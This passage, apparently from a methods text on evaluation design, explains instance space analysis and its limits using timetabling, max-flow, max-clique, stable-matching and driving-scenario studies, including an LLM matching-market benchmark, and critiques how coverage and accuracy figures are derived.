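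The best-performance figures also contain some noise, because Smith-Miles and Muñoz broke ties at random when deciding which program was best, and 45% of the instances were ties. In an area where every instance is tied, chance alone would determine which program has the higher purity.

An unmarked region is easy to misread as a shared weakness. Both programs found timetables with few clashes around many of the Udine timetabling problems, yet PYTHIA predicted good performance from neither there. "Good" meant at least equalling the other program, and neither program won consistently, so the area stayed unmarked. An absolute threshold on the number of clashes would probably have marked it as a strength of both. A reader can check whether an unmarked area is a failure by looking up the definition of "good" and then the raw scores.

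Smith-Miles and Muñoz recommended adding real timetables from other universities, because 21 from one university are not enough to tell where the others would fall on the map. They report that a follow-up study added 54 and considered 1,857 features instead of the original 32.

### Estimating the boundary

CLOISTER estimates how far the map could extend if instances took more extreme combinations of the selected features. It has four steps:

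1. Take the lower and upper bound of each feature.
2. Form every combination that puts each feature at one of its two bounds. These are the corners of a box in feature space.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of features. Delete any corner that puts two strongly positively correlated features at opposite extremes, or two strongly negatively correlated features at the same extreme. The analyst sets how strong the correlation must be.
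4. Project the remaining corners onto the map with the matrix *A* and draw their convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would make if stretched around them.

With *m* features there are 2<sup>*m*</sup> corners, so each extra feature doubles the number. The seven timetabling features give 128, ten give 1,024 and eighteen give 262,144. A computer can still check that many, but thirty features would give more than a billion.

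In the three-feature projection from the last section, suppose the features are a question's length, the rarity of its vocabulary and the number of inferences it needs, each scaled from −1 to 1. A question's first coordinate is length plus inferences, and its second is rarity minus inferences. The eight corners of the feature space project to a hexagon with an area of 12. Suppose also that length and inferences are strongly correlated in the suite, because its writers made questions long only when they wanted many inferences. CLOISTER then deletes the four corners that combine a long question with few inferences or a short one with many, which shrinks the outline to a parallelogram with an area of 8.

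The new boundary excludes items that could occur in real use. A user might paste in a long contract full of rare legal terms and ask for one date that it states outright. This item has high length, high rarity and few inferences, so it lands at (0, 2), outside the boundary. The correlation came from the habits of the people who wrote the suite, but CLOISTER uses it to limit which items count as possible.

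Bounds taken from the suite cause a similar problem. If its longest document has 2,000 words, no corner of the boundary can represent a longer one, even if users regularly send documents of 50,000 words. The suite may then fill its boundary completely despite lacking such documents. Smith-Miles and Muñoz allow the analyst to substitute theoretical bounds where they are known. For document length, a reasonable upper bound would be the longest input the model accepts, rescaled in the same way as the other values. Changing the bounds doesn't help with a property that SIFTED has already dropped, such as language in an all-English suite.

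The boundary can also enclose too much. *A* is linear and the hull is convex, so the outline includes everything between the corners, whether or not real items could have those features. *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features* (2022) describes it as an empirical boundary around all the driving scenarios that testers could generate, including those missing from the analysis. Other driving research uses the filled part to calculate a coverage percentage. The estimated boundary depends on the suite's own extremes and correlations, so a high percentage may mean only that the suite is consistent with itself.

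### What blank and filled areas prove

A blank area on the map means that the suite tests none of the feature combinations that map there. Because the projection merges combinations, a filled area guarantees only that the suite tests at least one of them. This mattered in Christiansen and Smith-Miles's study, where each problem consists of a table of distances between locations and a table of flows between facilities. Of the six features on their first map, four described only the distances and none described only the flows. MMAS was stronger in the upper left of that map. They then made 115 hybrid problems by pairing distance tables from one generator with flow tables from another. Some landed among the existing points in the upper left, and BMA won most of those. They made another 180 problems by designing new flow tables for distance tables that had favoured BMA. Five of the six designs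 yielded problems on which MMAS reliably won at suitable settings.

The first map had no direction for flows because the existing tests mainly varied the distances. When Christiansen and Smith-Miles redrew it with all 738 problems, only one of the seven selected features came from the original six. The new map also separated the two programs less cleanly, and the researchers concluded that their 40 candidate features did not fully capture what makes a problem suit MMAS. An evaluator relying on the first map would have considered the upper left well tested.

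A blank area may not be a coverage gap, because it may be impossible for any item to exist there. In timetabling, for example, each course has at least one lecture, so no instance can fall in an area that requires more courses than lectures. An analyst can look for similar constraints among the features. The most convincing check is to construct an item that falls in the area, since one success proves that such items are possible, although failure is only weak evidence that they are impossible.

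Items that would fill an empty region may also be possible but not worth testing. The maximum-flow map had wide blanks at the bottom and right, inside the estimated boundary. Alipour and colleagues traced these to tiny networks, which all four programs solve almost instantly, so tests there would not distinguish the programs. For a language-model suite, evaluators would similarly check whether users send such items, or whether failure on a rare one would be serious.

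Some blanks are just the spaces between scattered points, especially in a small suite. A blank probably needs no special attention if it is no wider than the usual distance between neighbouring items, and the items around it are similar on the original features and have similar results. A wide blank is a coverage gap if it remains when the analyst rebuilds the map and relevant items can be placed in it. Smith-Miles and Muñoz suggest giving priority to gaps where PYTHIA's classifiers are uncertain. That is sensible, but a classifier can also be confident and wrong far from any data, so a few trial items are worthwhile in the other gaps too.

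### Bias from the choice of benchmark instances

Alipour and colleagues began with 8,508 networks from 16 published generators and a collection of computer-vision problems. Their first map had sparse areas, so they used new generator settings to bring the total to 25,401. This filled many of the holes but also created dense clumps of similar networks, which can distort the feature selection, the projection and the classifiers.

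To fix this, they thinned out the clumps. Two networks count as similar if the distance between their feature values is below a threshold. The procedure deletes one of two similar networks if every program has the same label on both. Otherwise it keeps both, because the disagreement is evidence that the features are missing something. They used the smallest threshold that made the spacing of the networks acceptably even. They applied the procedure both before and after feature selection, since dropping a feature changes which networks count as similar.

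The thinning also provides a measure of how well the features explain performance. In the final set, 37% of the networks were close to another network on which at least one program had a different label. Alipour and colleagues attribute this partly to two programs that perform almost equally in those regions, so small differences in running time can change a label. Even so, the six selected features leave a good deal unexplained. The same calculation would take little computation for a language-model benchmark and would give the share of questions with nearly identical feature values but different results.

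Thinning can't correct for what the tests were designed to do. The generators predate the pseudoflow family of algorithms and were designed to challenge its older rivals. The one pseudoflow program in the study was good on 75.2% of the networks and had by far the largest footprint, but Alipour and colleagues warn that the tests may not be hard enough for it. A benchmark would have the same bias if it contained only questions that one older model got wrong, since a newer model with different weaknesses would look stronger than it is.

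They also could not fill all the remaining gaps. Some needed larger networks than they had the resources to store and solve, and the existing generators may be unable to fill others at any setting.

### Predicting results outside the tested region

*Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (Sharman and Hassini, 2025) tests whether a map built from small problems can predict results on much larger ones. The maximum clique problem is to find the largest group of nodes in a network that are all directly connected to one another. Sharman and Hassini ran five programs on 6,138 graphs, mostly from collections of social and collaboration networks, and kept five of 35 features. MOMC did best on 74.7% of these graphs. FastWClq was best on 23 of them, and HGS, which uses a neural network, was best on none.

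The test set consisted of 34 harder graphs from two other benchmark collections. Their median size was 945 nodes, compared with 47 in the training set, and most of them fell in a part of the map with no training graphs. Sharman and Hassini report that PYTHIA predicted the best program for 30 of the 34 (88%) and one of the best two for 33 (97%). However, in their graph-by-graph results, the predicted and actual winners differ on at least seven graphs, so the 88% should be at most 79%.

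Even the lower figure is impressive, because always choosing MOMC, the usual winner in the training set, would have been right for only about five of the test graphs. PYTHIA correctly selected FastWClq or HGS for 19 graphs. It can recommend a program that has never won because it learns separately where each program does well. The relationship between the features and performance evidently held beyond the training data.

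There are two reasons for caution. First, many of the test graphs are near-duplicates (one pair has 714,129 and 714,130 edges), so the 34 graphs amount to far fewer than 34 independent tests. Second, "best" refers to a score that divides relative running time by relative clique size, which heavily rewards speed. On one graph, HGS counted as the best program with a clique of 32 nodes, although another program found one of 45, so the recommendation would not have suited someone who needed the largest clique.

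Judging by this result and the quadratic assignment study, distance from the tested points is a poor guide to whether a prediction will hold. Sharman and Hassini's predictions mostly held across a blank region, but Christiansen and Smith-Miles found reversals in the middle of a region filled with tested points. In both cases, the researchers had to run new tests to find this out.

### Generating instances at target points

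The simplest way to fill a gap is to change the settings of a generator whose instances already fall nearby, as Alipour and colleagues did. If that fails, an analyst can use a genetic algorithm to create instances in the gap. The analyst chooses a target point there, generates a batch of candidate instances, measures their features and calculates how far each is from the target. The genetic algorithm keeps the closest candidates, combines and randomly alters them, and repeats the process until one is close enough. The search does not need to run the algorithms under test, so it does not favour instances that are hard for a particular one.

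Muñoz and Smith-Miles, in *Generating New Space-Filling Test Instances for Continuous Black-Box Optimization*, used this approach to evolve mathematical functions on which to test optimization programs. They chose targets in three ways and measured the typical error per feature, in standardised units:

| Target | Error, functions of two variables | Error, functions of ten variables |
|---|---|---|
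| The features of an existing function | 0.039 | 0.085 |
| A new combination of eight features | 0.141 | 0.236 |
| A point on the two-dimensional map | 0.004 | 0.077 |

Points on the map were the easiest targets because infinitely many feature combinations correspond to each point, and the search needs to find only one. Finding one fills the empty spot, but the analyst doesn't choose which. To test a particular combination, it is better to target the full set of features, even though the search will miss more often. When it missed, Muñoz and Smith-Miles could not tell whether the target was impossible or their search had just failed to reach it.

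A problem evolved to reach a target point on the map is not always a sensible test. At the far edges of the map, the evolved functions were mostly flat and had little structure. Similarly, when Christiansen and Smith-Miles tried to evolve the numbers in a flow table directly, they often got tables that were almost entirely zeros. They switched to evolving five settings of a generator that always produces a usable table. For each candidate group of settings, they generated ten problems and averaged the second to fifth smallest distances from the target, so that one lucky hit would not count. A language-model suite would need a comparable safeguard, because a question written to reach an empty region may be incoherent, whether a person or a language model writes it.

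New instances can overturn earlier conclusions. According to MATILDA, the graphs that Smith-Miles and Bowly evolved to fill the graph-colouring map cast doubt on conclusions based on existing generators alone. In Muñoz and Smith-Miles's experiment, three leading optimization programs were generally less likely to solve the new functions than the standard ones. The main exception was that one program tended to solve the ten-variable functions generated for target points on the map faster than similar standard functions.

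Generating new problems can also show when to stop. Christiansen and Smith-Miles evolved problems toward eight points around the outside of their second map, starting from eight different distance tables. When they redrew the map with these problems added, six of the seven selected features stayed the same. Only one had stayed the same in the previous round, so the map had begun to stabilize, at least for those two programs and those 40 candidate features.

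## Maps of matching problems built from exact distances

The maps described so far all start from a list of candidate features, and a property missing from the list cannot appear on the map. For some problems, researchers can avoid choosing features by calculating directly how much two instances differ. Boehmer, Heeger and Szufa (2024) did this in *A Map of Diverse Synthetic Stable Matching Instances* for the problem of pairing people according to their preferences.

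### Stable roommates

In the stable roommates problem, an even number of people, called agents, each rank all the others from best to worst. A matching divides the agents into pairs. Two agents form a blocking pair if each prefers the other to their assigned partner. A matching with no blocking pairs is stable.

Some instances have no stable matching. Suppose three agents, *a*, *b* and *c*, each prefer the other two to everybody else, and *a* ranks *b* first, *b* ranks *c* first, and *c* ranks *a* first. Three agents cannot all be paired within the group, so at least one of them, say *a*, has a partner from outside it. But *a* would rather be with *c*, who ranks *a* first, so *a* and *c* block the matching. The same thing happens if *b* or *c* has the outside partner.

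In the two-sided version, traditionally called stable marriage, agents rank only the members of the other side. A stable matching always exists in this version, and the deferred acceptance algorithm that Gale and Shapley published in 1962 finds one. Agents on one side propose in order of preference, and each agent on the other side keeps the best offer so far and rejects the rest.

### Comparing whole instances

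Instance space analysis would describe each matching problem by features and keep the features that predict how well algorithms perform. Boehmer and colleagues instead wanted to know whether a set of test instances is diverse and how the random generators that researchers use compare with one another, so they needed a measure of similarity that did not depend on any algorithm's results.

This makes their map more stable when researchers add a new algorithm, which can change the axes that PILOT chooses but not the distance between two sets of preference lists. But the distance counts every difference between the lists, even differences that don't affect any algorithm, so researchers need separate experiments to show that neighbouring instances behave alike.

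The distance also must not depend on the agents' names. Renaming Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan as agents 1 to 4 while keeping their rankings the same does not change the problem, so the distance between the two versions should be zero.

One natural measure, the Spearman distance, adds up how many places each agent moves between two rankings. Between *b*, *c*, *d* and *c*, *d*, *b*, for example, *b* moves two places and the others move one each, so the distance is 4. Comparing two instances means giving every agent in one a counterpart in the other, renaming the agents accordingly and adding up the distances between the counterparts' lists. The distance between the instances is the smallest total that any choice of counterparts can produce.

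Finding the best counterparts is hard because the choices interact. Making *x* the counterpart of *a* also changes a name in every other agent's list, so the best counterpart for one agent depends on the choices made for all the others. Boehmer and colleagues tried every possible choice, of which there are 479,001,600 for twelve agents, the largest number of agents they could handle within weeks. They also proved that a fast general method would solve graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, for which no polynomial-time algorithm was known.

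### The mutual attraction matrix

Boehmer and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing names with positions. Their mutual attraction matrix has one row per agent. The first entry in an agent's row is the rank that the agent receives from its first choice, the second is the rank it receives from its second choice, and so on.

In one of their four-agent examples, everyone's ranking follows the same order:

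| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | 1, 1, 1 |
| *b* | *a* | *c* | *d* | 1, 2, 2 |
| *c* | *a* | *b* | *d* | 2, 2, 3 |
| *d* | *a* | *b* | *c* | 3, 3, 3 |

Agent *c*'s first choice is *a*, who ranks *c* second, so *c*'s row starts with 2. Its second choice, *b*, also ranks *c* second, and its third choice, *d*, ranks *c* third. The row for *a* is all 1s because *a* is everybody's first choice.

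In a second example, *x* and *y* are each other's first choice, and so are *z* and *w*:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* | 1, 3, 3 |
| *y* | *x* | *z* | *w* | 1, 2, 2 |
| *z* | *w* | *y* | *x* | 1, 2, 2 |
| *w* | *z* | *y* | *x* | 1, 3, 3 |

The mutual attraction distance is the smallest sum of absolute differences between the two matrices over all ways of pairing their rows. The best pairing here matches *a* with *z* (a difference of 2), *b* with *y* (0), *c* with *x* (2) and *d* with *w* (2), so the distance is 6. Because the rows contain no names, the difference between two rows does not depend on how the others are paired. Standard algorithms can therefore find the best pairing quickly, in time that grows with the cube of the number of agents.

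The matrix does not identify the agents doing the ranking. A row might show that an agent's second choice ranks the agent third, but not who the second choice is. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate the effect with two six-agent instances. One consists of two groups of three like the *a*, *b*, *c* group above. In the other, the agents form a ring, and each ranks the next agent first and the previous one second. In both instances, every agent's first choice ranks the agent second, and every agent's second choice ranks the agent first. The remaining preferences also produce the same numbers, so the distance between the instances is zero. However, the instance with two groups has no stable matching, while the ring has two.

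Combining many copies of each instance gives two instances at distance zero, one with a stable matching and the other with many blocking pairs in every matching. This cannot happen with the Spearman distance. If two instances are at Spearman distance 5, a matching that is stable in one has at most 5 blocking pairs in the other.

On instances with twelve agents, the mutual attraction distance had a correlation of 0.80 with the Spearman distance. A simpler measure, based only on how highly the others rank each agent, had a correlation of 0.46. The mutual attraction distance is therefore a good approximation on average, but it gives little information about whether a stable matching exists.

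Working backwards from a matrix to an instance is also hard. Boehmer and colleagues proved that deciding whether any set of preferences produces a given matrix is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast method that always works. An analyst who finds an empty region cannot count on filling it by writing down a matrix that belongs there and turning it into a test.

### The map of 460 instances

Boehmer and colleagues used ten random generators to produce 460 instances of 200 agents each, with 20 instances at each of 23 settings. The simplest generator gives every agent a uniformly random ranking. In the Euclidean generator, agents are random points on a line or in a square and prefer those nearby. The Mallows generator starts from one shared ranking and randomly changes each agent's copy. Others give agents scores on several qualities, or divide them into two groups and have them prefer members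 of their own group. The researchers included one generator to fill a part of the map that would otherwise have been empty.

They also added four extreme cases as landmarks:

- Identity: all agents share a single ranking, apart from leaving themselves out.
- Mutual agreement: if one agent ranks another in tenth place, the other ranks them tenth in return.
- Mutual disagreement: the higher one agent ranks another, the lower the other ranks them in return.
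- Chaos: a matrix built from a formula, with no natural interpretation. It is far from the other three and lands near the uniformly random instances.

Mutual agreement and mutual disagreement are as far apart as any two instances can be. With many agents, every other pair of landmarks is about two-thirds of that distance apart.

The researchers placed the points by calculating the distance between every pair of instances and running a force-directed algorithm. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary layout and moves the points as if springs connected them, until the forces balance. It does not minimise a single overall error, and two runs can give different layouts. Each point's position also depends on which other instances are present, and unlike PILOT, the algorithm provides no formula for placing a new instance.

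The map's directions had no predefined meaning, so Boehmer and colleagues looked for one afterwards. Horizontal position closely follows mutuality, which they measure by adding up the differences between each entry of the matrix and its column number. A lower score means that preferences are more mutual, and the first four-agent example scores 8 while the second scores 4. Distance from the identity landmark reflects how much agents disagree about who is desirable. Both quantities are computable from the preference lists, so they could also serve as structural features in instance space analysis.

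The flat map only roughly preserves the true distances. For each pair of instances, the researchers put the map distance and the true distance on the same scale, then divided the larger by the smaller. The average ratio was 1.8, and most errors came from placing instances too close together. Placement was nearly perfect around mutual agreement and mutual disagreement and worst in the middle. The largest ratio was 48, for two uniformly random instances that the algorithm had put side by side.

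### What the experiments found

Several properties changed smoothly across the map. One was the average number of blocking pairs in a randomly chosen matching, which is high near mutual agreement and low near mutual disagreement. If preferences are mutual, an agent who would rather be with somebody else is likely to find that the feeling is returned. (One sentence in the 2024 paper reverses the direction, but the explanation next to it agrees with the preprint, *A Map of Diverse Synthetic Stable Roommates Instances* (Boehmer, Heeger and Szufa, 2022).)

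As the pair of six-agent instances would suggest, an instance's position showed no clear relationship with whether it had a stable matching. The generator mattered more. Euclidean instances always have a stable matching, but they rarely did after small random changes to the rankings. Still, each of the 460 instances had a matching with at most four blocking pairs.

The researchers also looked at the matching that gives agents the best partners on average, regardless of stability. In most instances, only a few pairs blocked it. Instances near identity often had more than 1,000 blocking pairs, as did those from a modified Euclidean generator in which some agents prefer distant partners. The modified generator's instances behaved very differently from their neighbours on the map, so a reader would have been wrong to judge them by their position.

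Boehmer and colleagues measured how long a commercial optimization program took to find the stable matching that gives agents the best partners on average. The program solved Euclidean instances quickly and those near identity and mutual disagreement slowly. In similar studies of elections, by contrast, uniformly random preferences are typically the hardest. The results cover only one program and one task, so they do not show that these regions are hard in general.

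### Why uniformly random tests are not enough

Of the 19 earlier experimental studies that Boehmer and colleagues list, 17 used uniformly random preferences, and nine of those used nothing else. In the map experiments, agents in uniformly random instances got roughly their 15th choice out of 199 on average, under stable matchings chosen to give the best average partner. In instances generated close to mutual disagreement, the average was never better than the 60th choice. A researcher who tested only uniformly random instances might therefore wrongly conclude that stable matchings generally satisfy people well.

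The uniformly random instances behave alike even though their matrices differ widely. The average distance between two of them is 0.59 of the maximum, the largest for any generator, compared with 0.07 for Euclidean instances on a line. Two unrelated random numbers between 1 and 199 differ by about 66 on average, which would put two random matrices roughly 0.67 apart, and choosing the best pairing of rows reduces this only slightly. So most of the distance comes from random detail that averages out in the experiments. A large average distance between test items is therefore weak evidence that a suite is diverse in any way that matters.

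A later study of the two-sided version shows that small distances can mislead too. In *Worst- and Average-Case Robustness of Stable Matchings*, Boehmer and Boehmer (2024) took the two-sided dataset with 50 agents on each side and asked how many swaps of neighbouring names in agents' lists it takes to make a stable matching unstable. In almost all instances, one swap was enough to break the matching that deferred acceptance produces. They therefore added an instance where this takes 50 swaps, along with 80 random variations of it, bringing the dataset to 544 instances.

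Looking for blank areas on the map would probably not have revealed this gap. In the two-sided mutual disagreement instance, deferred acceptance gives every proposer their first choice and every receiver their last, and a single swap can break the matching. Moving each receiver's last choice to the top of their list produces the instance whose matching takes 50 swaps to break. Under the mutual attraction distance, these two instances are only about 8% as far apart as mutual agreement and mutual disagreement, so the new instance would lie close to a landmark already on the map.

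### Matching problems as test items for language models

Matching problems also appear in AI tests, where they have an unusual advantage because a program can compute many of their properties exactly. In *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025) gave seven language models 2,850 questions about two-sided matching. They varied the instances systematically but did not draw a map.

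The questions came from 300 sets of preferences, with 10, 20 or 50 agents on each side. At each size, half of the sets were uniformly random. In the other half, all the agents on one side had the same ranking, known as a master list. A master list leaves only one stable matching, which is easy to find by going down the list and giving each agent their favourite partner among those still free.

There were four tasks:

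| Task | Questions |
|---|---|
| Produce a stable matching | 300 |
| Repair an unstable matching | 600 |
| Decide whether a given matching is stable | 1,050 |
| Answer questions about the preference lists | 900 |

The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the pattern of results is more useful. The table shows the percentage of stable matchings that the five reasoning models produced on the first task. Each figure is based on 50 questions.

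| Model | 10, random | 10, master list | 20, random | 20, master list | 50, random | 50, master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-70B | 70 | 72 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen-QwQ-32B | 76 | 90 | 14 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 96 | 68 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 98 | 42 | 86 | 0 | 54 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 98 | 98 | 90 | 88 | 8 | 40 |

The two models without special training for reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-2.0-Flash, never got above 8%, even with 10 agents a side.

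DeepSeek-R1 averages 63% over the six columns and o3-mini averages 57%, but on random preferences with 20 agents a side, o3-mini solved 34 of the 50 problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 21. DeepSeek-R1's overall lead comes from the master-list problems, especially the largest ones. Someone choosing between these two models for markets with varied preferences could easily pick the wrong one from the overall scores.

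Some matchings in the repair task had only one blocking pair, and a few changes would have fixed many of them. But starting from a nearly correct answer did not help. With master lists and 50 agents a side, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 54% when it started from scratch. At this size, one blocking pair involves 2% of the agents. In the complete matchings that the three strongest models returned, the average share of agents in blocking pairs was between 15% and 44%, so the attempted repairs often made the matchings worse.

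On the third task, the two weakest models were right about 80% of the time when the matching was unstable but only about 20% when it was stable. Hosseini and colleagues found that these models often invented blocking pairs. The models' overall scores, 57% and 58%, don't show this gap between stable and unstable matchings. The study's design implies that 600 of the 1,050 matchings were unstable, so a model that always answered "unstable" would also have scored 57%.

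The questions about preference lists were much easier for the strongest models. They included looking up an agent's fourth choice and deciding whether an agent would accept a new proposal. Gemini-2.5-Pro answered 99.7% of them correctly. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that small errors add up when a task needs many such steps. A model with an independent 0.3% chance of error at each step would complete 200 steps without a mistake about half the time.

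Including the deferred acceptance algorithm in the prompt made little difference. After fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples, Qwen-QwQ-32B solved every problem with 10 or 20 agents on each side but still none with 50, although the training examples included problems of up to that size.

### Which properties a program can compute

For every item in this study, a program can compute the number of agents, whether one side shares a master list, how many blocking pairs a proposed matching has, how many proposals deferred acceptance would make, the mutuality score, and the mutual attraction distance to any other item. It can also check every answer and count the stable matchings, though counting is slow for large instances. These values don't depend on an annotator's judgement, so they avoid the errors that arise when people or models rate the features of ordinary test questions.

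Exact features do not by themselves explain a failure, because several of them may change together. Going from 10 to 50 agents a side makes the procedure longer, but it also increases the number of names in the preference lists from 200 to 5,000, so either change could cause the drop in scores. At the largest size, random and master-list problems both contain 5,000 names. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved 8% of the random problems and 40% of the master-list problems, so the number of names alone cannot explain its failures.

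The landmarks from the map suggest a sharper test, because Hosseini and colleagues used only two kinds of preferences and neither is designed to produce mutual agreement. With 50 agents a side, deferred acceptance makes 50 proposals under mutual agreement and 1,275 if everyone on each side has the same ranking, though the prompts would be about equally long. In the second case, a model might notice that the lists are the same and pair the agents off in order, without simulating any proposals. The number of proposals may therefore be a poor measure of how hard the item is for a model, even though it measures the algorithm's work exactly.

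Wording is harder to measure. A program can count the words in a prompt, but there is no fixed rule for measuring how clear the instructions are or how strongly a model associates a story about men and women with a textbook algorithm. Hosseini and colleagues tested one change of wording, replacing men and women with workers and tasks, and found no significant difference for two models. Gemini-2.0-Flash already failed almost every problem, so only o3-mini could have shown much of a drop. With 50 problems of each kind, a drop of ten percentage points could also have gone undetected.

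The mutual attraction distance treats two items as identical if they differ only in the agents' names or the order of the lists. That is correct for the underlying matching problem, but the names and the order are part of a language model's input and may change its response. An evaluator can check this by shuffling the names and the order of the lists, running the model again and comparing the success rates. If they differ, the map needs features of the prompt as well as the matching problem.

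## What the method has shown for driving-system tests

Automated driving tests are the closest so far to a direct application of instance space analysis to an AI evaluation suite. The test items are scenarios run in a simulator, such as a car changing lanes in traffic or following a winding road, and each run ends safely or unsafely. Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, used maps of these scenarios to measure how thorough a suite is, building on their earlier study, *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, added measurements of how the car behaves during the run.

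### Why driving scenarios suit the method

In a lane-keeping test, the item is a list of coordinates that trace the middle of a road. A program can apply fixed rules to that list to compute the road's length, number of turns and sharpest angle. The simulator also records what the car does as numbers. *SensoDat* (Birchler, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2024) provides logs from 81 simulated sensors, with readings such as wheel speed and brake temperature. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) describes a contest in which programs compete to generate difficult roads. The pass mark there is also a measurement, since the car fails if more than a set share of it, for example half, is outside its lane.

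*Software Testing of Generative AI Systems* (Aleti, 2023) proposed extending the approach to generative AI, but noted that someone would first have to develop a way to extract features from the tests.

Coding driving features still involves some judgement. The earlier study codes traffic lights on a rising scale from no light through green and orange to red. PILOT fits straight-line trends, so it treats "no light" as one step below green, which is debatable.

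These maps also differ from the timetabling map because each suite tests a single driving system, so there are no rival footprints to compare. The studies call a scenario "effective" if it makes the car fail, so each map shows where one system is unsafe.

### What the first maps showed

The earlier study analysed two suites. The first tested Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, in city traffic on simulated San Francisco roads. Of its 28,946 scenarios, 12,930 ended in a collision or a breach of the safety distance. The second tested the lane-keeping driver that comes with the BeamNG simulator, on roads designed to force it out of its lane.

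The unsafe scenarios lay mostly in the right half of the Apollo map, as did scenarios with hard braking, low initial speed and many obstacles. Some features mattered mainly in combination. Hard braking tended to go with failure when the light was green or there was no light, but not when it was red. Neelofar and Aleti attribute this to the traffic behind the car, which has slowed or stopped at a red light but is otherwise moving at full speed. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the map and did not run scenarios that changed only the light.

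Another selected feature, the distance to the nearest obstacle, needs careful interpretation. Small to medium distances were associated with failure. If the distance comes from the recording of the run, it partly restates the outcome, because getting too close to an obstacle is one of the definitions of failure.

The lane-keeping suite provided a stronger test of whether the patterns generalise. Neelofar and Aleti trained five classifiers on 1,294 roads from one generator, Frenetic, using three features: the median angle of the turns, the number of right turns and the length of the road. They then used the classifiers to predict the test outcomes on 514 roads from a different generator, AmbieGen. The classifiers performed better with these features than with randomly chosen ones. Their F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of failures found, were 0.77 to 0.82 with the three features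 and 0.62 to 0.68 with the random ones.

### The coverage percentage and the blank areas

Neelofar and Aleti turned the map into a coverage figure:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{area of the suite}}{\text{area inside the boundary}} \times 100$$

The area of the suite takes in only dense clusters of scenarios, and the boundary is CLOISTER's estimate, built from the smallest and largest feature values in the suite. The results were as follows:

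| | Apollo | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate features | 61 | 15 |
| Selected features | 10 | 3 |
| Area of the suite | 29.84 | 18.40 |
| Area inside the boundary | 91.28 | 36.79 |
| Coverage | 32.69% | 50.01% |

The two maps have different features and axes, so their percentages can't be compared and don't show that the lane-keeping suite is more thorough. The lane-keeping map also leaves out weather and other traffic, because its candidate features describe only the road.

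Under this definition, adding an unusual test can also make a suite look less thorough. Suppose a tester adds one road much longer than any other in the lane-keeping suite. The maximum length rises, and the boundary moves outwards, say to an area of 40. The new road is an isolated point, so it adds nothing to the suite's area, and coverage falls from 50% to 46%. A boundary fixed in advance would prevent this. Neelofar and Aleti suggest that one could come from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive.

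Because simulations are slow, they recommended prioritising the blanks in areas where failures were already common, which were the right half of the Apollo map and the upper left of the lane-keeping map. This is a reasonable way to find more failures quickly, but it favours weaknesses that resemble known ones.

Neelofar and Aleti left the generation of new scenarios to future work, so these maps don't show how many of the blank areas can contain a valid scenario or how often the car would fail there. Plotting the AmbieGen roads on a map built from the Frenetic roads would be an easy first check of which blank areas are reachable.

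Empty regions of the instance space that new tests could fill may still be unimportant. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025) point out that testers generate many critical scenarios in simulation without knowing how closely they resemble real crashes and near-crashes. A scenario can follow all the simulator's rules but be of little use as evidence about public roads.

### Testing the measures against failures

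*Towards Reliable AI* proposes three measures: the area of the suite, the area of the failing region and coverage. Neelofar and Aleti checked whether these measures indicate good testing by comparing them with the number of failures in a suite. They used 28,964 Apollo scenarios (the earlier study gives 28,946) and 5,639 lane-keeping scenarios from the AsFault generator. About 45% of the scenarios in each suite were failures.

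They drew 30 samples of 2,500 scenarios from each suite. The share of failures ranged from 5% (125 scenarios) to 75% (1,875) in steps of five percentage points, with two samples at each of the 15 levels. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure and the number of failures, which shows how closely the samples' rankings on the two quantities agree.

The area of the failing region had a very high and statistically significant correlation with failures in both suites. Coverage had a moderate correlation that was not significant, and the area of the suite had a very low one. Neelofar and Aleti also tried four existing diversity measures, and none was reliable. For example, Shannon's index, which is high when a suite contains many different feature values in similar numbers, had a strong positive correlation with failures in the first suite and a negative one in the second.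 They conclude that the area of the failing region is an effective measure of test adequacy. Computing it for 10,000 scenarios takes under 50 seconds, including drawing the map.

### How much of the correlation the design builds in

More failures will usually cover more of a map, so some positive correlation was certain before the experiment began. The rule for drawing the failing region strengthens that correlation. Where safe and unsafe scenarios overlap, an area counts as failing only if the failures outnumber the safe runs, so changing the share of failures in the sample changed which areas counted as failing.

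The size of this effect is easy to calculate. Take an area of the map where a fraction *p* of the scenarios in the full suite are failures, and draw a sample in which the overall share of failures is *q* instead of 45%. Sampling multiplies the ratio of failures to safe runs everywhere by the same factor, so in that area it becomes

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{q/(1-q)}{0.45/0.55}$$

The area counts as failing if this value is above 1. When *q* is 5%, *p* has to be above 94%, but when *q* is 75%, *p* only has to be above 21%. An area where 40% of scenarios fail would therefore be left out of the failing region in the sample where *q* is 5% and included in the one where *q* is 75%, even though the car and the scenarios in that area are the same.

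The correlation establishes little, because it would be strongly positive even if position on the map had nothing to do with safety. If the labels "safe" and "unsafe" were shuffled at random and the 30 samples drawn again, every part of the map would have roughly the same share of failures as the sample as a whole. Hardly any of the map would count as failing in samples where that share was below half, and nearly all of it would where the share was above half. Running this control on the real data would show how much of the reported correlation this effect leaves unexplained.

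The comparison with the other measures is uneven because the area of the failing region is calculated partly from the outcomes, which all the measures were supposed to predict. Shannon's index and the rest use only the features of the scenarios.

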